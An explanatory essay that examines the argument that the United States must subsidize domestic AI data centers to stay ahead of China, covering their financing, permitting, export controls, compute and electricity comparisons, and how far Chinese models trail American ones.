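# Building AI data centers at home or leaving them to China: the argument and its use in seeking public support

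## What is being built, who pays for it and why governments are involved

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of the specialized computers that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. A few American technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on them. Some in the industry also want government help in the form of tax credits, loan guarantees, faster permits and relief from state rules. Executives and officials often defend these requests with the domestic buildout argument, which is that the United States must build AI data centers at home, with public help if needed, because otherwise its rival China will lead in AI.

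### Inside the building

The chips are the expensive part. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which do enormous numbers of simple multiplications in parallel. The American company Nvidia designs most of the GPUs on the market. Technicians mount the chips in servers, stack the servers in racks and join the racks with fast cables, so that tens of thousands of chips can work on one job. A substation lowers high-voltage electricity to a usable voltage, and batteries and diesel generators take over if the grid fails. Almost all of the electricity becomes heat, which fans, chillers or liquid piped past the chips must carry away. The industry calls the resulting computing capacity "compute".

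Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled public data on about 500 AI supercomputers. The largest in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 chips and hardware worth about $7 billion, and it needed 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households.

Builders state the size of the largest sites in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Floor area is a poor guide to a site's computing capacity, and chip counts are hard to compare because chips change with each generation. Colossus needed about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. On the trend that Pilz and colleagues extrapolated to June 2030, the leading site would have two million chips and need 9 GW, or 4.5 kilowatts per chip. Power is also a fair guide to cost. Dividing their hardware cost estimates by their power estimates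 gives roughly $23 billion per gigawatt in 2025 and $22 billion in 2030, excluding the building and the power plant.

Electricity is the input most likely to run short. The performance of the leading systems grew about 2.5-fold a year, while computing per watt improved only 1.34-fold, so their demand for electricity roughly doubled every year. Pilz and colleagues thought that chip production and investment could probably keep up until 2030, but they were much less sure about electricity, since no existing industrial facility draws anything like 9 GW.

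Companies use these machines to train AI models and to run them. Training builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers over weeks or months of calculation. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. PREA, an association of real estate investors, describes training as the heavy upfront expense and inference as the recurring work that earns revenue. Training works best at one very large site because the chips must exchange results constantly, though developers short of power may spread a training run over several places. Inference is easy to divide among sites because each request is small and a company can answer it wherever it has spare capacity.

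### Cash, bonds, leases and other people's money

In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) added up the forecasts that the four biggest spenders had given investors by October 30, 2026. Together, they expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings and equipment (capital expenditure) for the year.

| Company | 2026 plan as of January ($ billion) | 2026 plan as of October ($ billion) |
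|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |

Some of this money is spent outside the United States or on things other than AI data centers. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion it spent in the third quarter. The four companies together spent 84% more in that quarter than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, whose work is covered in Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*, projects that the whole buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That would average 3.63% of US economic output a year, a larger share than the railroad, highway or telecom booms took.

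For a long time the big firms could pay out of their own earnings, but that is getting harder. The four firms' combined free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital spending, fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year before. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Amazon's annual figure went from plus $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, as Chittum reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in the same round of results that demand still exceeded supply, so a lack of customers does not explain the fall.

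So the companies building data centers are borrowing. In January 2026, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) expected a shift from cash to debt in *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. The shift was well under way by autumn. The fullest count comes from the Federal Reserve's November 2026 report on financial stability, which Lichtenberg described in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026). Borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October, about five times the total for all of 2023. Such debt made up about 31% of the year's borrowing by investment-grade companies outside finance, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Fed put the amount outstanding in public markets at more than $1.1 trillion.

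These totals depend a good deal on which debt is counted. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported on November 26 that the Bank of England expected the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, to issue about $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year on their own. PREA puts all AI-linked debt at $1.2 trillion as early as October 2025. That is more than the Fed's figure a year later, after a year of record borrowing, so the two must measure different things. Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds that never trade on a public market, makes a full count even harder.

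Leases and contracts come to even more. A developer typically signs up a large technology company as tenant, then borrows against the lease to build. At seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle), the Fed found more than $1 trillion in leases that have not started. It also found more than $2 trillion in take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays whether or not it uses the service. A residual value guarantee commits a company to making up the difference if an asset is later worth less than a set amount.

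None of this $3 trillion appears as debt on the companies' balance sheets. This is less serious than it sounds because a tenant records a lease liability only once it receives the building. Moody's analyst David Gonzales told Fortune (2026), in reference to an earlier, smaller tally, that such leases were "yet to be on the balance sheet". The Fed cautions against adding the $3 trillion to ordinary debt. The total counts a payment due in fifteen years at full value, and some of the guarantees may never cost anything.

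Meta, for example, is financing its Hyperion data center through a $27 billion joint venture with Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm (Fortune, 2025). Blue Owl owns 80% of the venture, while Meta owns 20%, operates the site and rents it long-term. The venture sold bonds to pay for construction, and the asset manager BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them. This arrangement gives Meta its data center without borrowing the $27 billion itself, and the bondholders depend on Meta's rent for repayment.

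Shareholders also supply money, most plainly in Alphabet's $80 billion stock sale, which BNN Bloomberg (2026) mentioned in June. Chip designers and cloud companies invest in smaller firms that then spend the money on the investors' chips and services. Critics call this circular financing. In October 2026, the International Monetary Fund put such deals at $1.4 trillion and warned that they could deepen a market fall, according to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026).

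### Loans that may outlast the chips

A bank can expect an office block to be worth something in fifteen years, but it can't expect the same of chips. Google told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went into servers and networking equipment, which have useful lives of around six years. The other 35% went into data centers, which last between seven and 40 years. Yet most of the bonds that big technology firms sold in 2025 run for more than five years, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), and Eren (2026) found in *Building AI on credit* that long-term debt was paying for a rising share of the buildout.

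AI chips lose value even while they still work, because newer chips are faster. Pilz and colleagues estimate that AI chips generally improve about 1.38-fold a year, measured in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. At that rate, a new chip is about five times as fast as a five-year-old one, and anyone renting out the old chip has to cut the price to match. Borrowers are most likely to default when demand for compute is weak, which is also when a lender would get the least for their used chips.

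Chip designers try to ease this worry by guaranteeing the resale value of chips that smaller firms pledge as collateral. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's findings, highlights this practice. The guarantee protects the individual lender, but in a slump the designer would face many claims at once, just as its own sales fall.

Lenders have started to charge for the risk. Hyperion's bonds were rated A+ but still paid 6.58%, close to what riskier borrowers pay. 董 reported in *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录*, using Bloomberg data, that by late October 2026 some investment-grade bonds from US data center developers paid as much as 7.2%. The optimists have a case, because six years is an accounting estimate and old chips can keep earning money as long as demand exceeds supply.

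If it stops doing so, lenders and investors will lose money as well as technology companies. According to the Fed, high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private debt funds hold the riskier slices of developers' debt. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, developers, utilities and the funds that lend to them.

### Who has to say yes

Money does not settle whether a project goes ahead. A US developer also needs permits, and several levels of government issue them.

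Local zoning usually comes first. A city or county decides what can be built on a piece of land, and if its rules don't allow a data center, the developer has to ask for a rezoning or a special permit. The local board then holds a public hearing and votes. Neighbors have more influence at this stage than at any later one. Some places have adopted a moratorium, a temporary ban on new data centers.

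State governments are involved partly because they regulate electricity. In much of the country, utilities need a state commission's consent to build a power plant, raise rates or offer a large customer special terms. A data center's developer may never apply to the commission, but the commission largely determines how soon the power arrives and how much of the new equipment other customers pay for through their bills. State agencies also issue most of the air permits for backup generators and on-site gas turbines.

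Federal environmental review covers less than its reputation suggests. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their own decisions, so it applies when an agency leases out federal land, provides substantial funding or issues a permit, for example to fill a wetland. The agency may place the project in a category it has already exempted, write a short assessment, or prepare a full environmental impact statement, which can take years. A data center built on private land with private money often needs no such review, though a federal loan can trigger one. Congress can shorten federal review, the subject of permitting legislation in 2026, far more easily than it can change a county's zoning.

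### From controlling chips to building sites

The US government first focused on where AI chips were sold. It used export controls, which forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a license for it. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to sell China AI chips above certain performance thresholds or equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with slower versions that stayed under the thresholds, and a year later the department tightened the rules to cover those too. The controls also cover many chips made abroad, because the factories use American technology. Since then, the government has both tightened and loosened its policy. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a chip well above the old limits, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

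The location of data centers became a matter of policy on January 14, 2025, when President Biden, in his last week in office, signed an executive order on AI infrastructure that presented domestic data centers as a national security issue. He told the Departments of Defense and Energy to each find at least three sites on federal land that private developers could lease for very large AI data centers. The developers would have to pay the full cost and add enough new clean power to match their demand.

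One week later, on January 21, the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank joined Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a private venture to build data centers for OpenAI. Defense One's *Industry launches $100B AI-infrastructure effort to keep ahead of China* (2025) reports a planned investment of $100 billion at first and $500 billion eventually, with MGX of the United Arab Emirates among the investors. Oracle had already begun constructing ten buildings in Texas. Trump took credit for organizing the project but did not say what part the government would play. He explained his support by saying, "we want to keep it in this country. China is a competitor." Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI years before, replied online that the backers did not have the money.

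Trump's administration published its own program, the AI Action Plan, on July 23, 2025, under the title *Winning the Race*. In the infrastructure section, one of three, officials recommended new exemptions from federal environmental review for data centers, wider use of federal land and a larger electricity grid. The plan did not change any law by itself. On the same day, Trump signed an order that sped up federal permits for data centers and revoked Biden's January order. He also directed the Secretary of Commerce in the order to start an initiative to support qualifying projects financially, which could take forms including loans, loan guarantees, grants and tax incentives. That November, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a government guarantee to help finance AI infrastructure, as Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) recounts.

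## The argument stated premise by premise

When Friar raised the idea of a government guarantee, OpenAI had been making the domestic buildout argument for more than a year. Supporters seldom write it out in full. Pieced together from what companies and officials have published since 2024, it runs as follows:

1. The United States and China are in a contest for AI leadership, and compute decides it.
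2. The country where the compute stands controls it.
3. If Americans do not build a data center at home, China will build it, or someone else will build it for China.
4. Private money and existing rules will not deliver enough data centers in time.

Therefore, the government should give data centers financial support and remove the obstacles in their way.

### Why compute should decide the contest

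In a Washington Post essay published on July 25, 2024, "Who will control the future of AI?", OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described one future in which the United States and its allies develop AI and spread its benefits, and another in which authoritarian governments use it to entrench their power. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, quotes him as saying "There is no third option". Altman thought the United States was ahead but that its lead was "far from guaranteed", since China planned to lead the world in AI by 2030. He warned that if authoritarian states overtook the United States, they would force American companies to share user data and would build new cyberweapons.

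Altman connected winning the AI race to data centers by saying that infrastructure "is destiny when it comes to AI", as quoted in Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024). He argued that laying fiber-optic and coaxial cable early had kept the United States at the center of the digital revolution for decades, and he expected data centers and power plants to do the same for AI.

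The companies gave a more technical reason in 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. In OpenAI's submission, Chris Lehane, the company's vice president of global affairs, writes that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it" (Lehane, 2025). On a logarithmic scale, if ten times the compute makes a model one step better, two steps take a hundred times the compute and three steps take a thousand. Anyone who believes this will expect the leader to need far bigger data centers every few years. Anthropic's July report, *Build AI in America* (2025), likewise found that capabilities "continue to grow predictably" with the compute and energy used in training.

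Both companies are describing what improves a model. Premise 1 also requires that the country with the most compute ends up with the best models, and that having the best models amounts to leadership. Supporters mostly take those steps for granted. Utility Dive reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the race "the next Manhattan project", a reference to the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. *Response to Request For Comment* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called data center development essential to keeping US leadership in AI.

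Google was more restrained in its own Action Plan submission, *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). The company wrote, "We are in a global AI competition, and policy decisions will determine the outcome," but the submission's passages on energy and export controls do not mention China.

### Soil and control

Supporters rarely state premise 2 outright. Lehane comes close with the aim of "keeping sensitive American data on American soil". Anthropic (2025), in its Action Plan submission of March 6, gives more of the reasoning. It argues that some authoritarian governments were courting American AI companies with promises of cheap and plentiful energy. Companies that trained models or stored model weights (the internal numbers that make up a finished model) in those countries would risk theft of their work and "disruption or coercion by foreign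 powers". A host government can cut off a data center's power or send in the police, regardless of the lease.

OpenAI has not held to this premise consistently. In his essay, Altman called for a US-led coalition, with rules about which chips and data could go into data centers abroad. Lehane suggested that companies from trusted countries should keep corporate control of sites in allied states. Both proposals assume that the right owners and rules can make compute abroad safe enough.

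### Where the money goes instead

The clearest source for premise 3 is OpenAI's *Response to NTIA Request for Comments on Bolstering Data Center Growth*, a letter published on November 4, 2024 and addressed to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. OpenAI estimated that investors had yet to commit $175 billion in global infrastructure funds. It said any of that money that did not go to US-backed projects would go to "China-backed projects that leverage AI to cement and expand autocratic power", and it repeated Altman's line, "There is no third option."

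Those words had described a choice between two kinds of AI in July, but by November they described a pool of money. This claim is much more specific and harder to defend, because a fund manager who passes over a data center in Ohio has other options, such as buying a toll road. Lehane repeated the claim the following March, replacing the $175 billion with "hundreds of billions of dollars."

OpenAI also focused on who backs a project, not where it is built. It wrote of "U.S.-backed global infrastructure projects", so an American-financed data center in Norway would count as a success. The popular version omits this detail. Houston radio station KTRH summed up that version in the headline *Experts Warn If We Don't Build Data Centers, China Will* (2026).

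Anthropic's version is more modest. In March 2025, it argued that if power ran short at home, developers might have to move operations overseas or postpone research, and the foundation of the American AI economy could pass to "foreign competitors". It repeated the warning that July in its *Thoughts on America’s AI Action Plan*. But the articles it cited on governments courting AI companies are about the Middle East, not China. To reach premise 3, one must also assume that a data center in the Gulf would end up serving Beijing.

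### The premise that usually goes unsaid

The radio headline stops at premise 3, as do most slogans of this kind, and the omission is easy to miss. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) finds three implicit premises in the related case for dropping AI safety rules.

Premises 1 to 3 are reasons to want data centers in the United States, but not yet reasons for the government to pay for them. Four companies alone plan to spend more than $700 billion this year, and the government needs to act only if private spending falls short. Altman assumed it would when he urged policymakers to help build "significantly larger quantities" of data centers and power plants.

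The shortfall could lie in the rules or in the money, and the evidence that companies offer for the two is very uneven.

Anthropic makes a detailed case about rules in its July 2025 report. It expected the US AI sector to need at least 50 GW of electric capacity by 2028 and judged that the country was "not on track" to supply it. (In March it had asked for 50 GW by 2027.) It reached the figure in two ways. First, published forecasts put AI's worldwide demand in 2028 at up to 117 GW, and the United States accounts for almost half of data center power use today. These forecasts yield 50 GW only if the United States is to keep roughly that share. Second, Anthropic expected training one leading model to take 5 GW in 2028, or 20 to 25 GW for a handful of companies, with inference needing about as much again or more. Neither calculation is based on how much compute China will have.

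The timetable is the strongest part of the case. A gigawatt-scale data center takes up to two years to build, so a developer who wants to open in 2028 needs nearly all approvals by 2026. But utilities typically take four to six years to connect a new power plant to the grid, and new transmission lines have taken more than ten years on average since 2005. In China, construction permits typically take three to six months. China also added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States. It therefore seems less likely to run short of power, though these totals cover the whole economy, not just AI. Google called a potential lack of new energy "the core constraint" on AI infrastructure in the near term.

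Lehane used the word "rules" to cover more than the zoning and power line rules most people would think of when they hear that rules are holding up data centers. Besides faster permits and a possible national security waiver from federal environmental review, he wanted relief from the 781 AI-related bills then before state legislatures. He wanted Congress to override state regulation of AI models.

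The case about money is weaker. Lehane notes that data centers are "capital-intensive, particularly for newcomers" competing with the established cloud giants, and supports tax credits, loans, government guarantees and government promises to buy compute. OpenAI (2025) asked the Department of Energy that May for "capital and credit enhancement", meaning support that makes lending to a project less risky. OpenAI discussed infrastructure again in an October 27 letter to the White House science office.

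Asking for guarantees is odd in a document that also describes hundreds of billions of dollars waiting to be invested. The request makes sense if lenders have plenty of money but prefer to lend it to Google or Microsoft. In that case, however, a guarantee might mainly change which American company builds the data centers rather than how many the country gets, which is the subject of premise 4.

Of the three companies, only OpenAI sought help with financing the data centers themselves. Anthropic and Google asked for financial help with the power supply. Google wanted the government to take on some of the risk of investing in new energy and grid technology. Anthropic proposed loan guarantees for nuclear power and for makers of transformers and circuit breakers, who hesitate to expand because they fear that AI's demand for power "might flag".

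### What happens without each premise

The conclusion does not follow if any one of the four premises is false.

If there is no contest, or if something other than compute settles it, data centers are an industry like any other and have to compete for public money with ports and hospitals. If location does not give control, the United States could lead just as well with data centers in Canada or Japan. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) take a similar position in *The Compute Coalition*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They agree that AI infrastructure will shape the balance of power, but they want democracies as a group to pull ahead.

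Premise 3 links any particular site to China. Without it, a data center that a county in Ohio turns down may go to Texas or Finland, or may never be built, and China is no better off. If premise 4 fails, the country gets its data centers even without the subsidy, which then benefits only their owners.

The argument needs all four premises to be true, so a person can find each one plausible and still reasonably doubt the whole. For example, someone who is 80% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41% sure that all four are true (0.8 to the fourth power). The premises are not independent, so this figure is only illustrative.

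### Some capacity, or as much as possible

Someone could accept all four premises and still not know how much to build or what to pay. Supporters answer these questions in two quite different ways.

The weak version is that some secure capacity at home is worth paying for. Lehane gives the example of models trained on classified data, which the government may want even though there may be no commercial market for them, and which would need well-guarded computers. This version requires only mild premises: compute matters for some government work, some of that work would be unsafe abroad, and private customers are unwilling to pay for it. It does not need premise 3, because a secret military model must be kept somewhere secure whatever China builds.

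The strong version is that the country must build as much as possible, as fast as possible. In a September 2025 blueprint, OpenAI (2025) called for "thinking big, acting big, and building big" and promised to do more than keep pace with China's scale. In the summer of 2026, Independent Women, an American advocacy group, called data centers "the existential fight" that will determine who wins the AI race, pointing to a Chinese plan to spend about $295 billion on a national computing network over five years. The strong version requires premises 1 to 4 to hold for every gigawatt built, and the argument gives no point at which to stop building.

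Anthropic's 50 GW target is finite, but it is much closer to the strong version. Pilz and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of AI computing needs about $22 billion of hardware. At that rate, a single 5 GW site would need about $110 billion and 50 GW about $1.1 trillion, excluding buildings and power plants. A few secure government sites could be far smaller than either. Evidence that the United States needs some compute of its own is good evidence for the weak version, but advocates of the strong version must still make most of their case.

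### Jobs, chip supply and export controls

Three other arguments often turn up in the same documents. Each may be sound, but none of them is the domestic buildout argument.

One premise is about jobs and growth. OpenAI told the NTIA that constructing and running a 5 GW data center could create or support about 40,000 jobs, including jobs in restaurants and shops, and add $17 billion to $20 billion to a state's economy. Its job estimates ranged from 32,000 in West Virginia to more than 48,000 in Texas. When President Trump criticized New York's moratorium in July 2026, he called data centers "Money Machines for the state in which they are built", as Independent Women recounted. If these figures are right, the benefits don't depend on China having an AI industry, so a county can welcome the tax revenue while rejecting the idea of a race.

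Chip supply is a separate worry that building data centers at home doesn't address. OpenAI's letter to the NTIA described the concentration of advanced packaging in Taiwan as a vulnerability. Packaging is the step that joins processors and memory into a finished AI chip. A data center in Texas needs the same Taiwanese chips as one anywhere else, so a country that builds more data centers depends more on Taiwan. The remedy is to build chip and packaging plants, and someone could support subsidies for those while opposing any for data centers.

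Anthropic devoted a separate section of its March 2025 submission to the case for denying chips to China. It wanted the government to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for sale to China, and to reconsider a rule that let buyers in many countries order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's more powerful H100 chips without a license. OpenAI wanted to keep the ban on China but lift the limits on how much compute friendly countries could buy. Google complained that the existing rules burdened American cloud companies. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* describes the same divide, in which Altman casts AI as a contest between democracies and authoritarians while Anthropic presses for tighter controls.

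Export controls limit China's compute whether or not anyone builds a data center in Ohio. If they work well, they also weaken premise 3, because money that goes to Chinese projects then buys fewer good chips. A government can also support building at home while loosening export controls. Trump has promoted domestic data centers and agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers.

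## Is there a race with China, and does computing capacity decide it?

Premise 1 contains two claims, that the United States and China are competing for AI leadership and that compute decides who wins. Either could be true without the other. The two countries could be in a race that depends mostly on talent, or one could build up compute for a race the other has not entered.

### What each government wants

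American officials openly describe a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as a very capable person. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this recommendation along with more recent examples. Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in August 2026 that actions that "slow geopolitical rivals" are important.

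In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, set the goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, the target Altman cited in his essay. In October 2025 the Communist Party's proposals for the next five-year plan called for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips. The plan to spend about $295 billion on a national computing network followed in 2026. Some Chinese companies aim as high as American ones. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's main objective, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025).

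Spread over five years, $295 billion comes to $59 billion a year. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend about twelve times that in 2026. Chinese companies also invest their own money, so the real gap is probably smaller, but if spending is the evidence for a race, most of that spending is still American.

The Chinese government also seems to want AI mainly for use in the country's economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets adoption targets for AI agents and AI-equipped devices of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In July 2025, the government proposed a new international organization for cooperation on AI. China could seek widespread use of AI and a chip industry of its own without trying to be first to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human.

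### Whose race is it?

In "The most dangerous fiction", Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote him with approval and add their own evidence. They do not yet see secrecy and technology controls on the level of the nuclear arms race, and they see little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. They also point out that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and that groups with inside information and something to gain have exaggerated foreign threats before.

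A claim can be true even if the people making it benefit from it, and a serious Chinese program might well be secret. But Chinese companies keep publishing their best models for anyone to download. A government that thought those models were about to decide the balance of power would probably not allow this. However, Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

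The race among American companies is much easier to document. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". That prediction was about competition between companies, rather than countries. The leading American companies' models are now very close. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that on October 23, 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were tied at 53 points on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while another Anthropic model led with 58. Such close competition gives each company a strong reason to build quickly, whatever China does.

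The same scores make it hard to rule China out of the race entirely. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 55 that day, behind only the leader.

Talk of a race with China could start one even if none exists now. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which each country arms because it can't be sure why the other is arming, and both end up less safe. American officials talk of a Manhattan Project, block sales of the best chips and promote enormous data centers, and a cautious Chinese planner who saw this would prepare for the worst. If China does start to race, the skeptics who say it isn't racing will no longer be right, but supporters of the buildout will have helped to create the threat they cite.

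The United States and China clearly compete over chips, models and customers. The evidence that China is racing to superintelligence is much weaker, and this affects how much public money premise 1 can justify. Losing customers to Moonshot AI would be an ordinary commercial loss for American companies. Talk of destiny and Manhattan Projects makes sense only for a race to superintelligence.

### Who has the compute

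No government publishes a count of the world's AI chips, so researchers have to estimate. Pilz and colleagues added up the theoretical performance of every AI supercomputer they could find as of March 2025. The United States had about 75% of the total and China 15%. The dataset covered only 10–20% of world capacity, though they believed the shares were broadly representative.

On October 27, 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, published a newer estimate based on customs records. By its count, 72% of the AI computing power produced since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Customs records can show where the chips went because companies in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips (何映辰, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成*). The American share was still rising, to 78% of the computing power acquired in the first half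 of 2026.

Pilz and colleagues counted known machines and Epoch counted chips, so the drop from 15% to 10% does not mean that China lost ground. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of their total performance, because its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

Customs records can miss smuggled chips. In September, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. That is less than half the cost of the hardware in Colossus. Even with several more smuggling routes of that size, the United States would still be far ahead of China in computing capacity.

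The United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added worldwide doubles about every nine months. If American capacity has grown at that rate, a sevenfold lead is a little under three doublings, or about two years of growth, so China now has roughly what the United States had in late 2024. If Lehane's logarithmic rule is right and each step of improvement takes ten times the compute, the American advantage amounts to a bit less than one step.

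National totals also overstate what any one developer can use. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, but it thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. A country's total includes chips used for other purposes, such as recommending videos.

### Power without chips

China's advantage is in electricity. In its October 2025 letter to the White House science office, OpenAI said China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51 GW. It called the difference an "electron gap" and wanted the United States to build 100 GW a year. Most of the new capacity in both countries was solar, wind or batteries, so neither figure represents the steady supply a data center needs, but a gap of eight to one is too large for that to explain.

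How much China's growing electricity supply matters for AI depends on how much electricity its chips can use. Epoch AI estimates that Google has computing capacity equivalent to about five million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world's total. That implies about 20 million worldwide and, if China has 10% of them, two million in China. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip that Colossus needed, two million H100s would draw 3 GW. Chinese chips are less efficient, and if they need three times as much power, the total would be 9 GW, about 2% of the generating capacity China added in 2024.

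This calculation is rough, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for China's AI industry to be short of electricity. TIME also reports that a lack of chips is holding the industry back. China can't easily make up the shortage with domestic chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028 the figure could be around 1% if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

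MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that many of the data centers built during China's building rush of the previous two years were idle. Chinese media reported that up to 80% of new computing resources were unused. Inexperienced developers had often built the centers in remote places or for work that customers no longer wanted.

Good computing capacity is scarce. The Chinese company Moonshot unveiled its Kimi K3 model on July 17, 2026, and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand had overwhelmed its capacity, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). More buildings with power would have helped Moonshot only if they also contained suitable chips.

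The electron gap is therefore mainly an American problem. Anthropic's target of 50 GW for AI by 2028 is about as much capacity as the entire United States added in 2024, and American developers would face that shortage even if China did not exist. The gap would become a competitive problem if China obtained many more chips, from Nvidia or its own factories. TIME also makes this point and quotes someone who considers energy the input in which the United States is least competitive.

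### How far behind are Chinese models?

The best Chinese models trail the American ones by much less than the roughly two years they would if compute alone decided the contest.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed closed ones on December 3, 2026. Raschka used another Artificial Analysis index, which puts models from different years on a common scale, and looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each open-weight model's score. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so Kimi was about three months behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

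The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. It has since grown by a day each day because Moonshot has not released anything better. Customers could already pay to use the model on October 23, and counting from that date, the lag would have been 52 days. However, the method measures only past progress. By December the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points, and no one knows how long Moonshot will need to reach that score. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

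Other measures show a wider gap. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind closed ones since January 2026. Chinese models trail American ones by an average of seven months, according to a figure cited in TIME. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, intentionally or not, so the private benchmarks are probably fairer.

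Even ten months is less than half of two years. Chinese developers can do better than their country's share of compute suggests partly because some rent American chips abroad. They also benefit from better methods, and they can study what the leaders publish and train on the outputs of leading models.

### Better methods and more machines

Researchers call the improvement in methods algorithmic progress. Epoch AI defines it as using better algorithms or data to reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given capability. If a new method halves that compute, a developer benefits as much as it would from doubling its chips.

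On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan was a lead author of the 2020 paper on "scaling laws" that persuaded much of the industry to invest in compute. Kaplan (2026) adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each.

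Colossus could finish 10^26 operations in only about two weeks if it ran at 40% of its peak speed, which Pilz and colleagues put at 2 × 10^20 operations per second. Colossus drew 300 megawatts in March 2025, and by the estimate above China has about ten times as much compute, so China can train a model of that size. This result is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's July 2025 forecast that training one leading model would take 5 GW in 2028, although a lot could change in two years.

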